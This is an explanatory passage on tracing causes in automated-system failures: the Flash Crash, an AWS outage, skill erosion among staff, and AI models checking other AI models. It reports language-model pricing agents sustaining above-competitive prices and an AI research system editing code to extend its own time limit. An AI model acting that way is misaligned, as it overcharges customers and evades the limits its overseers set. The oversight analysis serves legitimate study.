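A fraud agency with one model can experiment on its own decisions, but nobody could run experiments on the American stock market during the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when prices fell 5 to 6 per cent in about five minutes and then recovered most of the loss within a quarter of an hour. No economic news explained the fall. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture traded at $39.98 at 2:46 p.m., one cent at 2:49 and $39.51 by 2:50.

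The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), two US regulators, investigated. Their staff published preliminary findings after twelve days and a full report on 1 October. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote the full report at length in *The Flash Crash*. In the official account, the trouble started at 2:32 p.m., when a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 "E-mini" contracts worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The report did not name the company, but others identified it as Waddell & Reed.

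The fund's program sold at a rate of 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and resold them to one another. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. For example, if 900 contracts changed hands ten times, they would add 9,000 to the volume, and the program would sell another 810.

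FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* gives the report's figures for the worst seconds. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts, about half the total volume, but added only about 200 to their holdings. By 2:45:28 there were almost no standing offers to buy. An automatic safeguard at the exchange then stopped E-mini trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover. According to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010), the sale that day took 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of 75,000 contracts had taken over five hours.

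The selling program was part of the explanation, but traders were already nervous and buyers were scarce. In his statement *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) concluded that there was "no one culprit".

Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every E-mini trade and the accounts behind it. They found that high-frequency traders responded to price changes in much the same way during the crash as on the three days before. The short-term intermediaries together never held a net position of more than 6,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000. These findings fit the official account well, but they don't independently confirm it, because the regulators' staff had based part of it on an early version of the same study.

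### A trader near Heathrow

In 2015 the CFTC and the Department of Justice accused Navinder Sarao, who traded from his home in London, of contributing to the crash. They alleged that he had "spoofed" the market by placing large sell orders that he intended to cancel. Other traders would see what looked like heavy selling and lower their prices, and Sarao could profit. Peterson (2015), in *More on “Flash Crash, or Flash in a Pan?”*, puts his alleged profits from spoofing at $40 million. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016, but the plea did not establish that he had caused the crash.

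Authorities took five years after the Flash Crash to name the trader accused of spoofing. HuffPost's *Lessons From the "Flash Crash" Regulatory Fiasco* says one reason was that academics had noticed the lopsided orders but could not see who placed them, because the law limits what the CFTC may disclose. The CFTC's own staff had better access. But trade records, such as those Kirilenko and colleagues used, leave out orders cancelled before they are filled, and spoofers place orders they intend to cancel.

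Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, therefore examined all orders within ten price levels of the market, to the millisecond. They found a build-up of sell orders far from the current price, consistent with the allegations, but similar build-ups on other days had little or no effect on later prices. They concluded that the crash would probably have happened without Sarao, and that the official account was enough to explain it. They also showed with a simulation that a large sale in a nervous market could produce such a crash.

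A simulation can show that an explanation is possible, but other explanations may fit equally well. Aldrich and colleagues concede that some trading programs may have been looking for exactly the signals that Sarao's orders sent, and that nobody can now rule this out. Analysts don't have the specifications of the programs that were running, and they cannot repeat the day without Sarao. The closest comparison is 9 August 2011, when the market was also nervous, message traffic was also very heavy, and prices moved much as they had before the crash. No crash followed, so those conditions were not enough by themselves to cause one, but the two days differed in too many other ways to isolate Sarao's effect.

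Prosecutors alleged that Sarao had contributed to the crash, whereas Aldrich and colleagues asked mainly whether it would have happened without him. These are different questions because someone can contribute to an outcome that would have happened anyway, as with the three flags against the benefits claimant.

The cause of the recovery is also disputed. Aldrich and colleagues found that reports of trades in SPY, a fund that follows the S&P 500, arrived increasingly late from about the time the crash began. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports began to be labelled as late, and prices started to recover immediately afterwards. The exchange's five-second pause came at almost the same moment, so either the pause or the label may have started the recovery. The late reports may also have been only a symptom of frantic trading, and Aldrich and colleagues call their observations preliminary.

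*So that's what caused that "flash crash"* cites a similar finding by Nanex, a market-data company. Price quotes from the New York Stock Exchange waited in a queue, and the exchange time-stamped them only when they left. A quote that had waited 20 seconds looked new to every program that read it. The late time stamps would also mislead an investigator who used them to put events in order.

### An outage that engineers traced in under an hour

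The October 2025 failure at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computers and databases to other companies, also arose from the interaction of automated components that each followed their instructions. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes how DynamoDB, one of its main databases, disappeared from the directory that computers use to find one another's addresses.

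A program called the Planner regularly wrote new plans for the directory. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, applied the plans independently, so that the service would survive if one copy failed. Suppose the plans are numbered in order. The first Enactor checked that plan 1 was newer than the plan in force and started to apply it, but ran into unusual delays. Meanwhile, the second Enactor applied plan 9. The first then reached DynamoDB's entry and overwrote plan 9 with plan 1, because it had checked the plan's age only once, at the start. The second Enactor then cleaned up by deleting all plans much older than plan 9. This included plan 1, which was now in use, so the deletion left DynamoDB with no address.

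The outage began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, and by 12:38 a.m. engineers had traced it to the directory entry. AWS doesn't say when they worked out the unlucky sequence of events behind it. The deletion had also left the Enactors unable to apply new plans, so the engineers restored the entry by hand, finishing by 2:25 a.m.

Engineers found the first fault quickly, but the outage lasted until 2:20 p.m. The system that manages AWS's physical servers had lost contact with many of them. When the database returned, the system tried to reconnect to so many servers at once that attempts expired before finishing and had to be queued again. Engineers had no established procedure for this and had to limit new work and restart machines. Later, programs that check the health of network equipment tested new servers before their connections were ready, so they repeatedly removed working equipment from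 service and then restored it. This increased the load on the checking programs, which delayed further checks and caused even more equipment to be removed. Engineers broke this loop at 9:36 a.m. by turning off the automatic removals.

### High prices without an agreement

Trading programs and directory programs can cause a visible collapse, but pricing programs may settle into a pattern that looks orderly while customers pay too much.

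Suppose two shops sell the same product, which costs them $6, and customers won't pay more than $10. A hundred customers a day buy from the cheaper shop, or divide evenly if the prices are equal. If both charge $10, each earns 50 × $4 = $200 a day. A shop that cuts its price to $9 gets every customer and earns $300. But if its rival responds and both charge $7 the next day, each earns only $50. Over the two days, the shop that cut its price earns $350, when it would have earned $400 by staying at $10. If both shops use pricing programs that have learned this from experience, the programs will keep their prices at $10 without exchanging messages or promises.

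Economists compare such prices with the Nash equilibrium of a single round, in which neither shop could earn more by changing only its own price. If the shops sell identical products, that price is close to cost, because each shop would otherwise undercut the other. Earlier experiments found that two programs using Q-learning, an algorithm that learns by trial and error, could hold prices well above this level. The programs needed long and expensive training, so the danger seemed remote.

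Language models need no such training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for rival firms over 300 rounds. Each agent saw both prices and its own sales and profit. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and they didn't mention cooperation or retaliation. The researchers tested two versions of the instructions, and prices rose well above the competitive level with both. One version added that lower prices usually sell more goods. The other just repeated the importance of profit, and it led to substantially higher prices than the first and near-monopoly profits. A manager could write either version without intending to overcharge customers. Fish and colleagues report similar results with a newer model, GPT-5.2.

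Other experiments suggest that the effect depends heavily on the number and type of agents in the market. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two agents instructed to value future profits set prices about 22 per cent above the competitive level. With three agents the figure was 36 per cent, but it fell to 11 per cent with four and 3 per cent with five. Pairing language-model agents with Q-learning programs prevented stable high prices. But Fish and colleagues found that their results held when the firms used different pricing agents, so it is still unclear whether mixing agents prevents high prices.

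How an agent is connected to the market also affects prices. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied a market with identical products, where ordinary learning programs usually end up pricing close to cost. Language-model agents that saw the full history of both firms' prices and set a new price every round could keep prices high. Agents that instead read summaries and set probabilities over a range of prices for many rounds at a time moved towards the competitive level when they faced each other. When different kinds of agent met, one sometimes set a high price that the other learned to undercut slightly, then briefly cut its own price to win customers back. Prices then keep moving, but both firms' prices can stay above cost. Bichler and colleagues conclude that an auditor must examine how a firm has deployed an agent as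 well as the agent's model and instructions.

### Telling high prices from ordinary competition

A high price alone is weak evidence of collusion. Two airlines may raise fares together because fuel has become more expensive, and an investigator rarely knows a firm's costs and demand as precisely as an experimenter does. Even when both are known, prices can stay high without any rule for punishing a rival's price cuts. In Bichler and colleagues' simulation, two copies of a simple learning program called UCB kept their prices near the maximum, though UCB learns only from its own profits and so couldn't have been following such a rule.

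A better test is to force one program to cut its price and see how the other responds. Ordinary competitors also lower their prices when a rival does, so the investigator should look for a cut that is deeper or lasts longer than the follower's immediate profit would justify. Fish and colleagues found statistical signs of such a pattern in their agents' normal behaviour. An agent tended to lower its price after its rival did, and the effect faded over several rounds. The instructions that led to higher prices also led to stronger and longer reactions.

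An investigator can also change how much weight the program gives to future profits. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, agents told to consider only the present priced competitively. If high costs had caused the high prices, this instruction would not have lowered them. Or the investigator could pair the program with a rival that always charges $10. If the program undercuts this rival but not one that retaliates, expected retaliation is keeping its prices high.

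With language models, researchers can also alter the agent's plans. Fish and colleagues returned their simulation to an earlier round, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it continue. The agent then set substantially higher prices than it had without that sentence. This is good evidence that such notes affect prices, but weaker evidence that they explain the original result, because only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned price wars.

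A test that looks only for matching prices would miss some forms of collusion. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents that could each sell several products divided the products among themselves. To detect this, an investigator would need to look at what each firm had stopped selling.

Fish and colleagues note that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu have begun to use generative AI for pricing. None of these experiments shows that such tools have raised prices in a real market. An investigator would need both firms' programs to run the tests in a real market, since each program may behave reasonably against a rival that doesn't react.

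### Why one cause was clear and another disputed

| Case | Clocks | Records | Owners | Could investigators find out what would have happened otherwise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS outage | One company could put the steps in order | Internal records and the programs themselves | One | Yes, by following the programs' rules |
| Flash Crash | Precise at the E-mini exchange, misleading for some share prices | Detailed orders, with traders' identities restricted | Many firms and exchanges | No, because the trading programs were private and the day was unrepeatable |
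| Pricing experiments | Numbered rounds | Every price, instruction and written plan | The researchers | Yes, by restarting from any round |
| Pricing in a real market | Each firm's own | Public prices, private instructions | Competing firms | Only with access to all the programs |

Good clocks and records were necessary in all these cases, but the Flash Crash shows that they aren't enough. The E-mini traded on a single exchange that used satellite time signals and recorded orders to the millisecond. Researchers had these detailed records and still disagreed about the cause, because they didn't know how the other traders' programs would have reacted without Sarao's orders.

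AWS could work out from its own programs that the old plan would not have replaced the new one if the first Enactor had checked the plan's age again before overwriting the entry. Fish and colleagues could not read a rule like this in their language models, but they could restart the experiment and change one thing. Either kind of access lets an investigator apply the but-for test. Both kinds are much easier to get when the systems have a single owner, which is probably why ownership seems so important in the comparison.

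AWS also had an easier question to answer, because a directory entry is either empty or not, whereas a 5 per cent fall in prices can have many causes that contribute different amounts. The rest of the outage, from the overloaded servers to the faulty health checks, is less simple to explain.

AWS's explanation is undisputed partly because nobody else has the records to check it. The company investigated itself and chose what to publish. Its account is detailed and plausible, and it includes embarrassing facts such as the missing recovery procedure. But the official account of the Flash Crash also looked fairly complete in 2010. Aldrich and colleagues could test the later case against Sarao only because the exchange sold its order records to outsiders.

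## When staff can no longer check the system

AWS engineers ended the first part of the October 2025 outage by restoring a directory entry by hand, so the company still had people who could do the software's job. An institution that automates a task for long enough may have nobody left who can do it or even recognise a wrong result.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The classic account of how staff lose the ability to check a system is *Ironies of Automation* by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), which is mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. She starts with a designer who thinks human operators are unreliable and automates as much of their work as possible. The operators keep whatever tasks the designer couldn't work out how to automate. They must also watch the automatic system and take over if it goes wrong.

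Taking over from an automated system requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator can bring a plant to a new setting smoothly, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. After years of watching a screen, the experienced operator may perform like the novice. He also becomes worse at diagnosing faults, because when the readings swing, he can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or he has misjudged his last adjustment. He usually has to take over because something unusual has happened, which demands more skill than normal operation.

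Operators also forget knowledge they rarely use, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the results. Bainbridge reported a worry that the automated plants of her day depended on operators who had once run them by hand, and that later operators wouldn't have this experience.

Monitoring a system is also difficult. Experiments have shown that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Making them write down the readings doesn't help much, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic controls can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until they no longer can.

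Benefits work has a similar problem. Suppose ten caseworkers decide 500 claims a week, 450 of them routine. The office automates the routine claims and keeps one caseworker for the other 50. She may manage well because she learned the rules on thousands of easy claims, but her successor will start with the hard ones. Bainbridge's "final irony" is that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely get to practise.

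Only part of her argument applies to offices. A caseworker usually has hours to think, whereas a plant operator may have seconds. But both need knowledge they can gain only by doing the work, which for a caseworker means deciding claims.

### Unused, lost or never learned

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without enough checking. People who show it may still have the skill to check properly. Skill decay is the loss of that skill through lack of use. New staff may never have acquired the skill.

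An agency could tell these problems apart by having a caseworker review an old case that the software decided wrongly, both with and without the software's recommendation on her screen. If she finds the error only without the recommendation, the problem is automation bias. If she misses it both times but found similar errors five years ago, her skill has decayed. If she misses it both times but joined last year and has only ever reviewed recommendations, she probably never learned the skill. The agency can confirm decay only if it tested her five years ago, which few employers would have thought to do.

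*The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article, cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots failed to act on problems that the automation had missed, or followed its faulty prompts. They made errors about 55 per cent of the time, even when the information they needed was available to check. Since they were working pilots, automation bias seems a likelier explanation than lack of skill.

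### An accounting firm that forgot how to do the work

All three problems seem to have occurred at a Northern European accounting firm with nearly 1,000 employees, which Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023) call AccComp in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*. In 2008 the firm began using software to manage its clients' fixed assets, such as buildings and machinery. If a client bought a machine for €100,000, its accounts might record €10,000 of the cost each year for ten years, while the tax rules let it deduct €25,000 in the first year. An accountant would then have to record the €15,000 difference and track it in later years. The software did this automatically and produced finished tax reports.

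The software worked so well that the accountants stopped checking it. They sent its reports to the tax office unexamined, and when the office had questions, one accountant copied the software's suggested replies. A help function showed how the software had processed each asset, but the accountants rarely opened it.

In 2015, managers withdrew the software to simplify the firm's computer systems. Some months later, the tax office and clients began asking about mismatches in the balance sheets. Nobody had been recording the differences in depreciation, because the accountants hadn't realised that the software used to record them or that anyone needed to. Consultants from the software's vendor had to trace the problem.

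Sue, one of the accountants, had 15 years at the firm and extensive experience with fixed assets, but she was now unsure how to do the work. Two of her colleagues had arrived around the same time as the software and had never learned the finer points. The firm had relied on one employee to keep up with the rules and teach the others, and that person left soon after the change.

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain this as a feedback loop. Staff can make a difficult task easier by practising it or by handing it to software. Software helps sooner, but it also makes staff complacent, so they pay less attention and lose skill. The task then becomes harder for them, which makes the software more attractive. Managers went through a similar cycle. Performance was good, so they saw no reason to enforce training. Testing the software would not have revealed any of this, since its reports were correct.

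The study is based on 25 interviews with 16 people, and nobody had measured the accountants' skills beforehand, so it depends heavily on what people remembered. The missing depreciation entries are stronger evidence.

By mid-2017 the accountants' skills were clearly recovering. They had attended compulsory training, studied tax law and used spreadsheets extracted from the old software to work out how it made its calculations. That last method worked because the software followed accounting rules that people could reconstruct. It would not help staff who had relied on a trained model, because they would find no such rules inside it.

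### Colonoscopy with and without AI

Few studies have directly measured people's skill after exposure to AI, and some of those are studies of colonoscopy. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems now mark suspicious spots on the screen.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues in The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology. They compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before the centres introduced it and in the three months after. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4 per cent) and 145 of 648 after (22.4 per cent). The confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

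The doctors may have become worse at finding adenomas, but the patients examined after the change may also have had fewer of them. The study wasn't randomised, and the review mentions differences between patients, seasonal variation and other trends as possible explanations. Missed adenomas leave no record, so the researchers couldn't count them to tell whether the doctors had become worse.

The closest thing to a replication is a Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026). It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, which is a rougher measure because it relies on the doctor's estimate of size.

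| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | Not compared | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change between the first and last phases in either group. The less experienced doctors seem to have kept some of their improvement, but the three of them with the lowest detection rates at the start did very few colonoscopies in the last phase. When the analysis adjusts for which doctor did each examination, the improvement almost disappears.

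The Norwegian result doesn't rule out a loss like the one in Poland. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval runs from roughly 23 per cent, which would be a fall, to roughly 31 per cent, which would be a rise. These doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it. If they mostly ignored the AI, they had little reason to lose skill.

Timing may matter too. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when they did the unaided examinations, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. If so, the Polish doctors may have kept their skill but come to expect the prompts. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection didn't decline after AI arrived. However, the experience the doctors gained during the study could have hidden a loss.

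The Polish comparison is closer to what an institution would face if its system failed while staff were relying on it, but so far it is a single, uncertain result.

### Learning to code with an assistant

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised test of whether people learn less when AI helps them. The participants were 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a library for writing programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The research was part of a fellowship programme at Anthropic.

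In Anthropic's summary, people who had the assistant scored 50 per cent on average, and those who did not scored 67 per cent. The paper gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 per cent, although it also reports 17 per cent. The difference was statistically significant on either figure. The assistant didn't make people significantly faster on average, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it.

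The largest gap was on questions about finding and explaining errors in code. Those without the assistant had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which probably taught them this skill. Employees who supervise AI-written code need the same skill.

How people used the assistant also seemed to matter. Four people who had it write the code averaged 39 per cent on the quiz, four who repeatedly asked it to fix or check their work averaged 24, and seven who asked only about concepts and corrected their own mistakes averaged 65. But these groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so those who asked about concepts may already have been better learners.

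The experiment measured what people knew shortly after their first tasks with Trio, and over half of them had at least seven years of coding experience, so it doesn't show how a recruit would develop over several years. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes a related experiment with logic puzzles. People who asked for AI help did worse once it was gone, though they may have asked partly because they were already struggling.

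*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that experiments have repeatedly found that people perform better with AI, but their ability to work without it afterwards stays the same or declines. It also says current evidence doesn't prove that AI is eroding learning at scale. Records of AI use mostly show how people apply skills they already have, so a shortage of new experts could take years to show up in them.

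### When managers don't recognise the skill

An institution can also fail to use expertise that its staff still have. In *AI Failure Loops in devalued work*, Kawakami (2026) summarises a review she and four colleagues did of AI in American child welfare, home health care and school teaching. Women do most of this work, and employers and the public often underestimate the skill it takes.

Kawakami describes six connected problems. Designers misunderstand the staff's expertise, put managers' needs first and leave staff out of the design. The institution then evaluates the system badly, forces staff to use it and blames them when it fails. This blame makes them look less skilled than they are, which seems to justify more automation of the same kind.

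Suppose a child-welfare model gives a family a low risk score because its records don't mention the mother's violent new partner. A social worker has met him on a visit. If the agency counts every departure from the score as an error, her decision to investigate will look like a mistake. If she follows the score and the child is hurt, the agency can blame her for not using her judgement. In both cases the agency doesn't learn that the records are incomplete, and the model will misjudge the next family whose records have the same gap.

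The review is based on published accounts and the team's own work with people in these jobs, so it can show how such loops arise but not how common they are. Robodebt partly fits the pattern. Colleen Taylor's skill hadn't decayed, and she understood the fault from handling cases, but her managers didn't act on it.

### The human reviewer as a safeguard

Many laws and policies assume that a human reviewer will catch the system's mistakes. According to the World Economic Forum article, European data-protection law restricts significant decisions made solely by machine, and regulators don't accept a token review. The reviewer must have the authority to overrule the decision and the knowledge to weigh the relevant data.

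Ben Green argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that people generally can't do the checking these policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies make matters worse, because the promise of a human check reassures the public about faulty systems and helps agencies and vendors avoid responsibility.

A reviewer can add errors. Suppose software recommends decisions on 1,000 claims and gets 50 wrong. A reviewer corrects 25 of these but also overturns 2 per cent of the 950 correct recommendations, which adds 19 errors. The total falls only from 50 to 44. If a better version of the software gets 10 wrong, the same reviewer, working at the same rates, corrects 5 and adds about 20, leaving about 25 errors instead of 10. An agency can't know whether review helps unless it measures how many mistakes reviewers correct and how many they introduce.

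This supports Green's view that agencies need evidence before they rely on human review. But counting decisions understates the value of a reviewer who, like Taylor, notices a fault that affects many cases.

Under Green's alternative, an agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all, show that its proposed form of human oversight works, and win public approval before adopting a system. This seems better than only requiring a human signature. But the agency would probably test its reviewers when they had recently done the work by hand, and Bainbridge's argument suggests the result would not hold for long. The agency would have to repeat the test every few years, including on new staff. Using another AI system as the reviewer would avoid boredom, but someone would still have to judge whether that system was right.

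### Can some skills safely lapse?

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues accept that people can safely lose skills that technology has made truly obsolete. Few drivers of automatic cars, for example, need to change gear by hand. The example doesn't show how to tell whether a skill is obsolete, so an institution still has to decide that for its own skills.

Bainbridge's discussion of shutdowns suggests one way to decide whether staff need to be able to run a system by hand. If a process is simple and cheap to stop, it can shut down automatically when something goes wrong, and nobody needs that skill. A benefits agency is more like an aircraft in flight, which has to keep flying, because claimants still have to pay rent while engineers repair the software.

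AccComp had seven years of easier work, then perhaps two years of painful relearning. If managers had planned the change better, this might have been worthwhile. But the accountants were legally responsible throughout for reports they could no longer explain, and the firm depended on its vendor to find out what had gone wrong.

### Can AI teach the skill?

The less experienced Norwegian doctors found more polyps with AI, but showed no clear lasting improvement after Pedersen and colleagues took it away. *AI Cosmos* (2026) describes a more encouraging randomised trial, in which 54 people learned programming with one of three AI assistants. Those whose assistant came with realistic scenarios and a place to write and test code improved most. But every group had AI, so the trial can't show whether any group learned more than it would have without it.

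The effect of AI use on learning may also depend on the learner. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for programming contests, from 2018 to 2025. A pattern of practice that may indicate AI use was associated with slower improvement among most users, but not among those on the rosters of elite competitions. The strongest programmers may use AI to supplement their practice while others use it to replace practice, but an observational study can't establish that this caused the difference.

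### Practice without the system

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them time on a simulator. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has imagined, so she thought training for extreme situations should teach general strategies rather than specific responses. She didn't test these remedies. The World Economic Forum article recommends regular work without AI, modelled on pilots who fly without autopilot, but doesn't report a test either.

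The evidence for unaided practice is therefore indirect. Shen and Tamkin's participants learned more when they worked without AI, and AccComp's accountants regained skill once they had to do the work themselves. Neither result shows how many hours of unaided practice an experienced person needs each month to stay competent.

Staff may also use AI when they are supposed to practise without it. In one of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 35 per cent of the people told to work without AI used it, and about a quarter still did in the next pilot, after stricter warnings. The researchers had to change recruitment platforms and watch screen recordings to be confident that people were complying.

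An agency could build the practice into ordinary work by having caseworkers decide a random 5 per cent of claims before they see the software's recommendation. A caseworker who handles 100 claims a week would decide five alone. The agency could then compare her decisions with the software's and investigate the disagreements, which might reveal faults in the software or gaps in her knowledge. Nobody has shown that five a week would be enough, and the comparison would miss any error that she and the software both made.

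## When one AI system checks another

An agency whose software decides a million claims a year would need more than 200 full-time caseworkers to review them all, if each could review twenty a day. A checking model, an AI system that reviews, grades or monitors another's work, is much faster and cheaper. Passi and Singh point out in *The Oversight Fallacy* that AI agents lose much of their practical value if people have to review every action. Developers have the same problem when they test new models. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) consider it untenable for people to review thousands of medical test cases for several models, and note that researchers increasingly use other models as "judges" instead.

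### What the checker sees

A checking model may receive only the final output, or it may also receive the transcript, the stored record of an agent's inputs, stated reasoning, actions and results. The output alone can be misleading. Passi and Singh give the example of the AI Scientist, Sakana AI's 2024 system for automating research. When some of its experiments ran over a time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. A checker that received only the results could not have detected this.

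The output can also omit a problem that the transcript records. *ProReviewer* (2026) describes an AI reviewer of scientific papers, tested on 115 papers with one planted error each. It caught 27 per cent of the errors, more than the systems compared with it. Some of the errors missing from its final review were in its working log, so anyone diagnosing the misses would need the log.

Some checks use numbers from inside a model, such as the probability it gives each possible next word. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) tests whether a second model's probabilities can reveal the first model's wrong answers. When Mistral-7B checked OLMo-7B, one measure based on Mistral's probabilities ranked a right answer above a wrong one about 81 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for OLMo's own uncertainty. When Llama-3-8B checked Qwen-7B, the same measure did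 worse than Qwen's own uncertainty, at 75 per cent compared with 82 per cent.

A checker that only rereads the case file won't catch errors in it. If a man's file contains a stranger's wages, the checker will also conclude that he earns too much. To catch the error, it would need separate evidence, such as his bank statements.

### How a worse checker can report fewer problems

Suppose the agency's software makes 1,000,000 decisions, 20,000 of them wrong. An independent checker, whose mistakes are unrelated to the software's, misses 10 per cent of the errors. A checker similar to the software shares many of its blind spots and misses 60 per cent. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose neither checker flags a correct decision.

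| | Independent checker | Similar checker |
|---|---|---|
| Errors flagged | 18,000 | 8,000 |
| Errors passed | 2,000 | 12,000 |
| Error rate in the agency's report | 1.8% | 0.8% |
| Share of passed decisions that are wrong | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| Errors expected among 2,000 passed decisions checked by hand | 4 | 24 |

The similar checker lets through six times as many errors, but the agency's report looks better. A manager who compared only the reports would choose the similar checker and might conclude that the software had improved.

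As the last row shows, staff can find out by taking 2,000 passed decisions at random and deciding each case again before seeing what either system concluded, so that automation bias doesn't hide the errors. This takes one person about 100 working days. If the staff find 24 errors, the agency can estimate that about 12,000 wrong decisions got through, probably between 8,000 and 18,000. Checking only flagged decisions would reveal false alarms but none of the missed errors.

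A sample of this size can miss a fault that affects few people. If the software wrongly refuses 500 veterans, 2,000 random decisions will include about one of them. To find such a fault, the agency would need to sample more heavily from small groups with unusual rules. The hand check also depends on staff who can still decide a case correctly without the software.

### Measuring shared mistakes

Two good models agree often simply because both are usually right. Suppose each is right 90 per cent of the time and their mistakes are unrelated. Both will be right on 81 per cent of questions and both wrong on 1 per cent, so their results will match on 82 per cent. At 50 per cent accuracy, the figure is only 50 per cent. Researchers therefore subtract the agreement expected by chance:

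k = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

If the two models with 90 per cent accuracy are both right or both wrong on 91 per cent of questions, k = (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5. k would be 0 if their mistakes were unrelated and 1 if they got exactly the same questions wrong.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, improve this measure in two ways. They count different wrong answers to the same question as disagreement, and they use the probabilities each model gives to the options. For a question with n options, if p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities the models give to the right answer, the expected agreement is

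p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)/(n − 1).

With four options and p₁ = p₂ = 0.9, that is about 0.813.

Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of 39 others without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B rated the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B correct 71 per cent of the time and Llama-3.1-70B only 67 per cent. But on the multiple-choice version of the test, Llama got 51 per cent of the answers right and Qwen2.5-7B got 41 per cent. Across 130 models, the more capable ones made mistakes that were more alike, even when the models came from different developers.

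Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, correct for accuracy more simply, by looking only at questions that both models got wrong. On one set of four-option questions, pairs of models gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. Some of the excess may come from questions with one especially tempting wrong answer. But Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions they both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models, so an agency could easily have bought both and assumed that their answers were independent.

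Models from 2026 also tend to make the same errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses in 400 pairs with known answers. Each was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By the paper's formula, n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ are equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. For these three models, that is 3/(1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4. This number measures how much evidence the judges' agreement provides, not how accurate their majority vote will be.

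Suppose the agency uses two checkers that each miss 10 per cent of the 20,000 errors. If their misses are independent, 200 errors get past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.56, the share is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.56 × 0.1 × 0.9, or about 6 per cent, which is about 1,200 errors. One checker alone would miss 2,000, so the second still helps, but much less than the agency might expect.

### Do models favour their own answers?

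Ansari and colleagues had eight models from 2026 answer 620 questions that doctors had asked in practice. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question, with the names of the models that wrote them hidden. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven models did, and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its own nearly three places higher. Removing the list of ranking criteria barely changed the result. Showing the models' names reduced the bias slightly, so hiding them offers little protection. The models were probably responding to style or a familiar way of reasoning.

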